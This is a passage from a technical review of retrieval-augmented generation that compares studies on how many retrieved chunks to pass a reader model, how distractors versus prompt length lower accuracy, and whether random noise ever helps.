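| 10,000 | 66 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 584 | 10 | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,730 | 96 | 890 |

The 890 chunks contain about 202,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 tokens, which is about as much text as eighty of the 600-token chunks in *U-NIAH*. Each figure is determined by the hardest question, so a typical question would need fewer chunks.

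In every row, the two-hop K is 15% or 16% of all the chunks. This would happen if a fairly constant share of ordinary sentences resembled the question more than the evidence does, because the number of sentences ranked above the evidence would then grow in proportion to the length of the text. A K that works on a small test collection can therefore fail once the collection grows, even if the questions stay the same.

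Small differences in wording also mattered. When Banerjee and colleagues rephrased the sentence about the vegan character to remove the word "he", its similarity to the question rose slightly for most of the names they tried. Among thousands of competing lines, a slight change in score can move a chunk many places in the ranking.

Reranking greatly reduced the number of chunks needed. On one of the million-character texts, the two-hop questions needed 920 chunks with embeddings, 1,061 with BM25 and 149 after reranking. For one-hop questions, the reranker always put the evidence first. But a reranker can promote only the chunks it receives, so the first search would still have had to return at least 920 candidates. The reranker has to process all of these, even though the reader's prompt is shorter.

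Planted facts might exaggerate the difficulty, so Banerjee and colleagues also used 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts. The top ten chunks contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

They then ran three readers on a sample of 50 questions. Again, all figures are percentages.

| K | All evidence retrieved | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
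|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 24 | 38 |
| 10 | 28 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
| 25 | 44 | 70 | 38 | 50 |
| 50 | 58 | 72 | 56 | 58 |
| 100 | 64 | 74 | 58 | 58 |
| 200 | 90 | 78 | 68 | 70 |

None of the three reached a peak, and each did best with 200 chunks, or about 51,000 tokens, although nearly all of that text was noise. With only 50 questions, one answer changes the score by two points, so small changes between chunk counts mean little, but the overall rise of 20 to 44 points is hard to dismiss.

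GPT-5 gained the least because its g was so high. At K = 4, only 14% of prompts contained all the evidence. Even if GPT-5 answered all of those correctly, it must also have answered about half of the others correctly with incomplete evidence.

### Choosing K for each question

One question's evidence may rank first and another's fortieth, so any fixed K is too large for some questions and too small for others. The Adaptive-k method sets the cut-off at the largest gap between neighbouring similarity scores. In the Corvane Bridge example, the scores were 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.31. The largest gap is between 0.58 and 0.31, so Adaptive-k would drop the chunk about the museum's closing day and keep the other four, including both gold chunks.

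*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that learns the cut-off instead, called LDAR ("learning distraction-aware retrieval"). A small neural network takes in the similarity scores of all the chunks, but not their text, and outputs a lower and an upper limit. The reader gets every chunk ranked between these limits, so the network can leave out the highest-ranked chunks as well as the lowest. During training, the network receives a reward whenever the reader answers correctly, so it can learn to pass less text to a reader that noise easily misleads.

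Shim and colleagues tested LDAR on novels, financial statements and academic papers, with names changed so that the reader models couldn't answer from memory. They used five open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and four closed models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 families. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three tasks (finding a fact, reasoning and comparing parts of a text) with texts of up to about 128,000 tokens.

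| Method | Open-weight readers | Closed readers |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 20.5 | 25.8 |
| Top-5 | 43.9 | 52.8 |
| Top-10 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| Top-25 | 50.2 | 67.8 |
| Top-50 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| Full text | 41.7 | 73.8 |
| Adaptive-k | 32.8 | 54.3 |
| LDAR | 60.6 | 79.7 |

For the open-weight readers, accuracy follows the inverted U and is flat from 10 to 50 chunks. Among the fixed settings, the closed readers did best with the full text. LDAR beat the best fixed setting by about 9 points for the open-weight readers, using a quarter of the text on average, and by about 6 points for the closed readers, using half. With texts of about 32,000 tokens, the gains were about 12 points for the open-weight readers and 6 for the closed ones.

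Adaptive-k did worse than simply taking the top ten chunks. On the fact-finding task it scored 64.4 against 80.3, even though it gave the closed readers 40% of the text on average, more than top-50 did. It must have cut off far too early on many questions and far too late on others. A gap in the similarity scores shows where chunks become less like the question, but the evidence may lie on either side of it.

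Shim and colleagues trained LDAR separately for each reader and task, on questions of the same kind as the test questions. When they tested it on HotpotQA and Natural Questions without retraining, its lead over the better of two baselines, the full text and a reranked top five, shrank. With open-weight readers, the lead was 4 points on HotpotQA and 8 on Natural Questions; with closed readers, it was 4 and 2.

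In a fourth task, the text never contained the answer and the reader was supposed to refuse. Training on this task taught the network to retrieve nothing or pick irrelevant chunks, so it was used only for testing. Open-weight readers did best on it with top-1 retrieval, scoring 84.9%, compared with 64.3% with LDAR. Including this task in the average moves the open-weight readers' peak from 50 chunks to 10, so the best K is smaller than in the table if unanswerable questions are common.

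Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried to predict K, the number of passages to retrieve, from the question alone. Their classifier estimates whether a question needs two, three or four reasoning steps, and the system retrieves that many passages. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, exact match was 16.2% with this method and 17.7% with a fixed K of 5. With a different retriever, even a perfect classifier did worse than the fixed K, at 12.8% against 14.1%.

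If a question needs three passages, a K of 3 is enough only when the retriever ranks those passages as the top three. If a distractor ranks among them, a K of 3 misses at least one needed passage. A fixed K of 5 can include up to two distractors and still retrieve all three.

The predicted number became useful when Iratni and colleagues added a reranker, a language model that picked that many passages from the usual candidates. Exact match on MuSiQue rose to 19.9%. Reranking can't add passages, so the gain can't have come from extra evidence. It suggests that noise was already reducing accuracy at K = 5, although the language model may also have changed the order of the passages. When the same model also chose the number of passages, the score was only 17.1%, so the classifier's prediction helped.

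On the news questions that Banerjee and colleagues also used, the classifier raised exact match from 60.1% to 61.9% even without the language model, and adding the language model raised it to 62.5%. The reader in all these tests was Flan-T5-XL, a 2022 model with about 3 billion parameters. A reader that copes better with noise would probably gain less from having a few passages removed.

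## Does the harm come from longer prompts or from misleading chunks?

Both longer prompts and misleading chunks can lower accuracy. In experiments that keep prompt length about the same, text that resembles the question usually lowers accuracy more than unrelated text does. Longer prompts can also lower accuracy when they contain no misleading text, though the clearest cases come from small models released in 2024.

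Raising K changes several possible causes of harm at once, so it can't show which one lowers accuracy. Each extra chunk makes the prompt longer, gives the model one more document to sort through, and often adds text that can distract it from the evidence. Jin and colleagues ruled out missing evidence as a cause of errors by putting a gold passage in every prompt, but their prompts with more distractors were also longer. Separating the causes requires an experiment that changes one and holds the others constant.

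### Replacing distractors without shortening the prompt

One way to tell is to swap misleading chunks for less misleading ones of the same size. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) did this in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, using SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are short phrases in Wikipedia passages. Each prompt had 20 snippets of up to 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In one version, the other 19 were the highest-ranked snippets from a BM25 search. The control replaced 15 of these with real snippets from much further down the ranking. The researchers filtered out any distractor that contained the answer. Both versions had the same number of snippets and nearly the same number of tokens, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from the content of the snippets.

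| Reader | Measure | Gold snippet only | With 19 strong distractors | With 15 of them replaced | Gain from replacement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Exact match (%) | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 6.0 (1.0 to 11.0) |
| | F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | 0.057 (0.016 to 0.099) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Exact match (%) | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 4.5 (−0.5 to 9.5) |
| | F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 0.068 (0.015 to 0.122) |

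The gains in answer inclusion were 7.0 points for Phi-2 (interval 1.0 to 13.0) and 9.0 points for Qwen (2.5 to 15.5). All the intervals except the one for Qwen's exact match exclude zero, so competition from similar text very probably caused some of the harm.

Most of the loss remained after the replacement. Phi-2 lost 28 points of exact match when the 19 distractors joined the gold snippet, and replacing 15 of them recovered 6 points, or 21% of the loss. Qwen recovered 15%. The rest may be due to length, but it may also be due to the four strong distractors still in the control prompt. If the first few distractors cause most of the loss, replacing the other 15 would recover little even if competition caused all of it. The low-ranked snippets may also have competed a little. A third version with 19 low-ranked snippets and no strong distractors would help show how much of the loss comes from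 length.

The result also depends on snippet length. With 80-word snippets, Qwen's gain in exact match disappeared and its gain in F1 shrank to 0.020. Repantis and colleagues suggest that longer snippets keep more of the context that supports the answer. The 19 distractors had also lowered exact match only from 31.0% to 29.5%, so there was much less to recover.

In a similar comparison, larger readers recovered far more when random documents replaced distracting ones. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B on four sets of questions. They gave each reader one relevant document, either alone, with three distracting documents or with three random ones. They also split the questions by whether the reader could answer them without retrieval, which gave 24 combinations of reader, question set and difficulty.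 On average, adding three distracting documents lowered scores by 9.6 points, while adding three random ones lowered them by 2.3. Distracting documents did more harm in 22 of the 24 combinations.

About three quarters of the loss therefore came from the distractors' resemblance to the question, compared with about a fifth in the experiment by Repantis and colleagues. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Yeh and Li replaced all the distractors and used much shorter lists and stronger readers.

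Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (*MUDDLE*, 2026) ran the comparison with whole documents and more recent models. Each of their 270 questions has one source document, typically about 28 pages long. They added two or four documents of 10 to 40 pages, either on a similar topic or chosen for other questions. The figures are the percentages of answers that a judge model graded as correct.

| Reader | Source alone | 2 similar | 2 unrelated | 4 similar | 4 unrelated |
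|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Four unrelated documents roughly tripled the length of the prompt, to about 360,000 characters, but lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.7 points. Similar documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than unrelated ones did at both sizes, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two sizes. The other two readers showed no consistent pattern. The prompts with similar documents were also 6% to 11% longer, so length could account for a little of the gap.

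### Adding length without adding anything to read

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, instead kept the evidence fixed and lengthened the prompt with text unrelated to the question. They put the evidence first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. The tasks were adding up a few variables from a list, solving maths word problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and writing short programs.

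The first filler was a collection of essays, which might still distract the model. The second was blank space. In the third version, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not use it when computing its answer. The model then worked from exactly the same text as in the short prompt, and the only difference was a larger gap between the evidence and the question.

With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B still lost between 20 and 50 points of accuracy, depending on the task, and Mistral 7B lost between 8 and 34. The distance between the evidence and the question can't fully explain the loss either. When Du and colleagues put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

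The models could also still find the evidence. With the exam questions extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama could copy out the evidence and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. Copying helped recover some of the lost accuracy. Mistral solved 35.5% of the maths problems when they contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, but 66.7% when it first copied out the relevant text and then answered from a new, short prompt.

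The larger commercial models generally lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the maths problems and lost at most 4 on the other tasks. Claude lost 68 points on the exam questions but 6 or fewer on the other tasks. The 68-point loss needs checking, particularly because the published figures for two of Claude's four tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

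These tasks mostly test calculation and reasoning, whereas many RAG questions only require the reader to find a fact. The small losses from unrelated documents in *MUDDLE* suggest that length matters less for such questions, at least with newer readers. It may matter more when the evidence is scattered. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) compared fairly short and fairly long contexts across 6,550 questions and found that the extra length lowered scores by about 0.9 points more when the evidence was widely dispersed than when it was concentrated.

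Even a very large increase in prompt length may have only a modest effect. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning over networks of linked facts in contexts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% throughout, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real loss, since even an 11-point drop did not reach significance.

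### More documents in the same number of tokens

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while holding the total length fixed. They used questions from MuSiQue, each of which comes with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs. Two to four of these contain the evidence, and the rest are distractors. The researchers removed distractors in stages until only the evidence paragraphs were left. At each stage, they kept the length constant by extending the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages, which also kept the evidence in roughly the same place.

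Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally had F1 scores 5% to 10% higher with fewer documents. The smaller versions of each model showed the same trend more weakly. Qwen2 scored about the same with any number of documents.

This doesn't conflict with Du and colleagues' findings. They varied length with no competing documents, while Levy and colleagues varied the documents at a constant length, so both can be right. Levy and colleagues also tested the evidence paragraphs on their own. Scores were much higher than with the full-length prompts, as Du and colleagues would predict, but these short prompts also contained nothing distracting.

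It's less clear that the number of documents caused the harm. Each paragraph that the researchers removed had come up in a search for the question, and they replaced it with more text from a page already in the prompt. The replacement text may have resembled the question less. The evidence paragraphs also grew longer as they removed the others, which could have made the evidence easier to notice.

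Another test makes competition the more likely cause. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, the larger models' scores rose with the number of documents. If the models simply had trouble handling separate documents, their scores should have fallen here too.

### Measuring how misleading a chunk is

The noise ratio doesn't show how misleading each chunk is. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a measure that does. They show the reader a question q and a single irrelevant passage p, and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is then

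DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

where P is the probability that the reader declines. A value near 0 means that the reader recognises the passage as useless, and a value near 1 means that it almost always tries to answer.

One test question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A language model wrote a distractor for the experiment describing a popular but mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Llama 3.2 3B declined to answer from this passage with a probability of only 0.032, so the distracting effect was 1 − 0.032 = 0.968. The same passage had a distracting effect of 0.043 on Llama 3.3 70B. A second distractor, which mentions other songs by the same singer in other films, had an effect of 0.023 on the 3B model.

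The first passage scored 1.0 for Falcon 3 3B. When the model received that passage together with the gold passage, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, even though the first passage calls this a misconception. When the second distractor replaced the first, the model answered correctly.

Amiraz and colleagues repeated this test on Natural Questions with seven readers. They called a passage weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if above 0.8. Adding one weak passage to the gold passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while adding one hard passage lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Llama 3.3 70B was the least affected, but its accuracy still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. Both conditions added one passage, so the difference is further evidence that a passage's content affects accuracy separately from the number of passages.

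A passage can get a high score on this measure without misleading the reader, because a reader that ignores the passage and answers correctly from its training hasn't declined to answer. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the scores mainly to compare passages for the same question, since this problem should affect those passages about equally. The rankings were similar across the seven readers, so a passage that misleads one reader is likely to mislead others, although the film example shows that the strength of the effect can vary a lot.

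### Declining to answer and answering wrongly

Irrelevant text can make a model answer wrongly or not at all, and both usually count as the same failure in an accuracy score. Yeh and Li counted them separately in prompts with a single document. The table gives their percentages for Gemma 3 27B on a set of trivia questions. "Known" questions are those the model had answered correctly without retrieval.

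| Document | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: declined | Unknown: correct | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 65.2 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| Distracting | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 | 0.7 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

A random document led the reader to decline to answer almost every time, even on questions it could otherwise answer. A distracting document led to a wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases. Accuracy was slightly lower with the random document, but a refusal is much less likely to deceive a user than a wrong answer. The base version of the same model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered 89.4% of those questions correctly with a random document, so most of the refusals seem to come from that training.

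Yeh and Li also measured how documents in the prompt change a model's internal computations. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. The final layer's hidden state at the last token determines how the answer begins. Random documents moved this state furthest from its value with no document, and the larger the shift, the more often the model declined to answer. Relevant documents moved it relatively little.

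In Llama 4, the states for random documents separated from the others by about layer 23. The states for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and still overlapped at the end. This fits the accuracy results, because a reader that can't fully distinguish a relevant document from a distracting one will sometimes use the wrong one.

In the last layers, the states for relevant documents also moved closer to those for no document. Yeh and Li take this to mean that the model's own knowledge dominates late in processing and weakens the influence of the retrieved text. A simpler possibility is that the states are close because the model is about to answer in both cases. It usually attempts an answer when given a relevant document or none, and usually refuses when given a random one. Changing the hidden states directly and observing the effect on the answers would help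 to decide between these explanations.

Yeh and Li also conclude that one relevant document keeps the reader stable in the presence of noise, but this holds only in comparison with having no relevant document. In their results, adding three distracting documents still lowered accuracy by an average of 13.7 points on questions that the readers couldn't answer from memory, compared with 5.5 points on questions they could.

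### Raising the share of noise from 0% to 100%

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, kept ten documents in every prompt and varied how many were gold. The scores below are for single-step questions. GPT-4 graded the answers, and a score of 100 would mean every answer was fully correct.

| Reader | No retrieval | 0% noise | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
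| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 84.1 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 59.9 | 44.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.8 | 81.9 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.2 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 |

Zhang and colleagues identify 50% noise as a critical threshold, beyond which accuracy collapses. The 8B model's score fell by 2.9 points between 30% and 50% noise and by 14.0 points between 50% and 70%. Qwen's score began to fall steeply only after 70%. The largest drop for all three models came between 90% and 100%, when the last gold document disappeared, so that drop reflects missing evidence as well as noise.

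The threshold is unlikely to apply to ordinary retrieval, because the gold documents were reworded versions of the same evidence. At 50% noise, the prompt still contained five copies of the answer. In *U-NIAH*, by contrast, answers to the three-needle question still averaged above 9 out of 10 at some prompt lengths with a noise ratio of about 97%.

The noise was also unusually harmful. Most distractors in other studies merely lack the answer, but about a third of the noise documents here were gold documents with the key facts replaced by false ones, which Zhang and colleagues call "distracting" documents. At 90% noise, a typical prompt therefore had one document with the correct answer and about three with planted errors. These errors help to explain why all three readers did worse with nothing but noise than with no retrieval. When the researchers tested each of the other kinds of noise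 separately, the steep decline began only at around 90% noise.

The results for questions that need several steps are harder to interpret because some of the supposed noise must have contained useful information. Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9 with no noise and 92.3 with 60% noise. With 100% noise it scored 65.9, well above its 47.7 without retrieval. The true noise ratios were therefore probably lower than labeled.

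### Short evidence among long distractors

The length of the gold passage also affects how well models answer when distractors are present. Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, surrounded gold passages of three lengths with the same distractors, about 20,000 tokens in total. For biomedical questions, the short version was a single sentence with the answer. The medium version added the database query that had produced the answer, and the long version also included the rows of data that the query returned.

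Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 48% of these questions correctly with the short passage, 62% with the medium one and 73% with the long one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77% with the short passage to 98% with the long one. Without distractors, both models scored at least 96% with either the short or the long passage, so the short passage contained enough information. The same trend appeared in general-knowledge and maths questions. Accuracy depended more on the passage's position in the prompt when the passage was short.

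The longer gold passages made the prompts slightly longer, yet accuracy rose. For these readers, any harm from the extra length was smaller than the benefit of more relevant text. But the design doesn't show why the longer passages helped. As Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge, lengthening the gold passage also raised its share of the prompt. In the biomedical questions, it also repeated the answer, since the data rows contained the same facts as the final sentence. An experiment could separate these explanations by padding the short passage with related text that doesn't repeat the answer and adjusting the distractors to keep the gold share constant.

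## Can irrelevant chunks improve answers?

Irrelevant chunks have raised accuracy in some experiments, but much of the gain seems to come from prompts that made readers fail when given only the gold chunk. Cuconasu and colleagues reported the best-known result in *The Power of Noise*, where random chunks improved accuracy by up to 35% while distractors lowered it. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2026, but when they rewrote the prompt, the effect disappeared in nearly every case. Even so, random chunks usually do much less harm than distractors.

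### The case for adding noise

Cuconasu and colleagues used NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions with answers of at most five tokens. Their four readers were Llama 2, MPT and Falcon, with 7 billion parameters each, and the smaller Phi-2. To save memory, they stored the readers' weights at 4-bit precision. They prompted the reader to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to write "NO-RES" if none of them contained the answer. They cut off every output after 15 tokens.

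In the first experiments, every prompt contained the gold chunk, placed near the question, far from it or midway between. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 questions that Llama 2 answered correctly.

| Other chunks | Gold chunk | 0 added | 1 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | Near | 56.4 | 42.8 | 38.0 | 41.2 | 37.8 |
| | Mid | 56.4 | – | 28.6 | 22.8 | 18.0 |
| | Far | 56.4 | 45.9 | 27.5 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
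| Random | Near | 56.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| | Mid | 56.4 | – | 40.0 | 33.7 | 29.8 |
| | Far | 56.4 | 47.3 | 31.1 | 35.3 | 34.7 |

Placement strongly affected accuracy, which was highest in the near position with either kind of chunk. Random chunks helped Llama 2 only in that position. Even there, adding one random chunk lowered accuracy by almost eight points, and the best score, with 14, was only 2.2 points higher than with the gold chunk alone.

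Results for the other readers were mixed. Four random chunks raised MPT's accuracy from 21.5% to 29.3% with near placement, and eight raised it to 30.4% with far placement. Phi-2 was 1.8 points above its starting score with two random chunks and 1.8 points below it with eight. Falcon's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 37.0%.

The 35% figure comes from a more realistic test, in which the retriever might miss the evidence. With the top four chunks from Contriever, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of 2,889 questions correctly. Adding 15 random chunks in front of these four raised accuracy to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 points, or about 35% of the starting score. With BM25 as the retriever, accuracy rose even more, from 20.3% to 29.3%. Cuconasu and colleagues therefore suggested retrieving three to five chunks and filling the rest of the context with random ones.

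Adding fifteen Reddit posts to the four Contriever chunks also raised accuracy, to 27.9%, and adding fifteen strings of random words instead raised it to 26.3%. If random words help about as much as Wikipedia text, the benefit can't depend much on what the added chunks contain.

### Attention entropy as an explanation

Cuconasu and colleagues tentatively suggest that random chunks prevent "entropy collapse". When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism gives each available token a weight, and the weights p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. Their entropy measures how widely the attention is spread:

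H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Attention entropy is higher when a model spreads its attention more evenly across tokens. With four tokens and natural logarithms, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give only 0.17. Earlier research had linked extremely low attention entropy to malformed output. In *The Power of Noise*, adding random chunks to the gold chunk roughly tripled the entropy.

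This is weak evidence, because entropy tends to rise whenever there are more tokens to spread attention over. The maximum for n tokens is log n, so a longer prompt raises it whether or not the added text helps the reader. A better test would have measured entropy with both distractors and random chunks, since distractors add about as many tokens but lower accuracy. The study compares random chunks only with the gold chunk alone. Cuconasu and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain the effect definitively.

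The low starting scores may instead explain the improvement. Llama 2 got 44% of questions wrong when its prompt contained only the instruction, the question and a 100-word passage with the answer, so anything that fixed some of those failures would have looked like a benefit of noise.

### Removing the obstacles one by one

Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the original experiments with Llama 2 and MPT and got similar results. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.5% with the gold chunk alone to 58.7% with 14 random chunks. They then tested newer readers and changed the set-up in stages, always keeping the gold chunk next to the question.

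One change was to add a chat template. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply, and a template adds those markers to the prompt. The original experiments used plain-text prompts. The other changes were to raise the output limit from 15 to 100 tokens and to remove the five-token rule and the NO-RES option from the instruction. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

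| Set-up | Llama 2: gold alone | Llama 2: 14 random added | Llama 3: gold alone | Llama 3: 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 16-bit precision | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| 100-token limit | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Revised instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

In the first row, random chunks seem to increase Llama 3's accuracy more than fourfold. But 73.6% of its outputs contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and 98.5% of those outputs were wrong. When asked how many people were on death row in the United States, the reader continued the prompt as if it were a worksheet, producing a blank line to fill in and a request to extract the answer, even though the gold chunk gave the number, 2,718.

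These failures became rarer as the number of random chunks grew, so accuracy rose. Mazuryk and colleagues don't establish why. A long stretch of text between the instruction and the answer may make the reader less likely to copy the instruction's wording. This would also fit the finding that random words work about as well as real passages.

With the chat template, Llama 3 mostly stopped producing placeholders, but the 15-token limit now cut off some outputs before they reached the answer. Some began "The answer can be found in Document", followed by a long document number and part of a title. From the published error rates and accuracy figures, we can estimate that cut-off answers rose from 15% of all Llama 3's outputs with the gold chunk alone to 48% with 14 random chunks. This increase accounts for nearly all of the 32-point fall in accuracy. Noise, which had looked very helpful to Llama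 3 because of the placeholders, now looked very harmful because of the token limit.

Truncation doesn't explain why Llama 2 improved in the same row. The same calculation shows that 49% of its outputs were cut off with the gold chunk alone and 53% with the random chunks, so the improvement must have come from a drop in other errors.

Raising the limit to 100 tokens fixed most cut-off answers, but Llama 2 still gained 14 points from noise. With the gold chunk alone, 52% of its wrong outputs contained "NO-RES", even though the answer was in the prompt. Some of these outputs also included an attempted answer. When asked whom the yellow rose of Texas was named after, a reader wrote "Emily Morgan" and then "NO-RES". The scoring method accepted only "Emily D. West", although the gold chunk gives Emily Morgan as her alias.

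Llama 2 stopped gaining from random chunks once the prompt no longer offered NO-RES as an answer or asked for five tokens. With the gold chunk alone, it then scored 20 points higher than under the original prompt, an improvement far larger than any gain from random chunks in that set-up.

### The remaining exceptions

Mazuryk and colleagues tested two revised instructions, using the chat template and the longer limit with both. The first told the reader to extract the answer from the documents. The second asked for a short answer based on the context and told the reader to respond "Unsure about answer" if it was not sure.

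| Reader | First instruction: gold alone | First instruction: 14 random added | Second instruction: gold alone | Second instruction: 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.3 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 87.0 | 85.1 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 81.8 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 85.7 | 83.2 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from noise under the second instruction, and its score rose slightly at each step from 10 to 14 random chunks. This may be a milder version of the NO-RES problem, because the second instruction also lets the reader decline to answer. The published error analysis covers only Llama 2 and Llama 3, so it can't confirm this. Qwen2.5 still scored almost nine points higher with the first instruction and no noise than with the second instruction and 14 random chunks.

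At 16-bit precision, random chunks improved accuracy only for MPT, which rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six, although Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that the effect persists at that precision. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 47.4% with ten random chunks. In a later 16-bit test with the same prompt, it scored 59.9% with ten. Mazuryk and colleagues changed the software that runs the models between the two tests, but they describe the effect of that change as negligible. Llama 2 did not improve meaningfully in either test, so 4-bit precision may have contributed to its original gain.

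Two important cases also remain untested. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't try the revised instructions with MPT, the reader that gained most when the prompt included the gold chunk, or with retrieved chunks, the set-up that produced the 35% figure. Llama 2 received those chunks with the same restrictive prompt, so an artefact is the most likely explanation there too, but a direct test would be easy to run and more convincing.

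### An earlier attempt to reproduce the effect

Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, had already found no benefit from irrelevant chunks. They gave Mistral 7B five gold chunks for questions from ASQA, then added five others from various levels of similarity to the question. The average share of accepted answers that appeared in the model's output fell from 50.7% to between 39.7% and 43.5%.

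However, they put the added chunks between the gold chunks and the question. Cuconasu and colleagues had also found that random chunks lowered Llama 2's accuracy when the gold chunk was far from the question, so the two results don't conflict.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, because Leto and colleagues may have run the noisy prompts on only 100 of their 948 questions. The published scores for those prompts all match multiples of one-sixtieth of a percentage point, as they would for 100 questions with two to six accepted answers each. The gold-only score doesn't. If they did use only 100 questions, each noisy-prompt score has a margin of error of about six points, and the sample may have been harder than the full set.

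In a separate test, they added chunks that ranked close to the top for each question. Mistral scored 49.9% with chunks ranked around fifth to tenth and 49.2% with those around 95th to 100th. They infer that more similar chunks are no more harmful than less similar ones. But they excluded only the gold chunks, so some added chunks may have contained correct answers. That would hide the harm from true distractors, especially on ASQA, where a question can have several answers.

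### Three kinds of "beneficial" noise

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoiserBench, a benchmark with seven types of noise, and classed three as beneficial: off-topic documents, strings of random words, and text mixed with web addresses or code. It classed false statements, distractors, misspellings and questions based on false premises as harmful.

The reader chose from four options: the correct answer, two false ones and "Uncertain". The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The first two score columns average results over seven sets of questions, and the last averages the results of eight readers on RGB, a set of 300 questions about recent news.

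| Noise alongside the gold chunk | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Eight readers on RGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 86.5 | 72.2 |
| Random words | 89.9 | 88.1 | 79.6 |
| Web addresses or code | 86.9 | 88.1 | 78.1 |
| Off-topic documents | 88.7 | 86.6 | 62.3 |
| Distractors | 85.4 | 83.7 | 66.2 |
| Misspellings | 84.0 | 83.8 | 66.5 |
| False statements | 45.6 | 34.0 | 25.4 |

Off-topic documents are the closest match to random chunks, and the evidence that they help is weak. They raised the average for Llama 3 and Qwen2 but lowered the average across the eight readers by 9.9 points, more than distractors did. Mistral 7B fell from 80.3% to 56.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models are more easily misled by irrelevant text. Off-topic documents may also have lowered scores by making some readers more likely to choose the "Uncertain" option.

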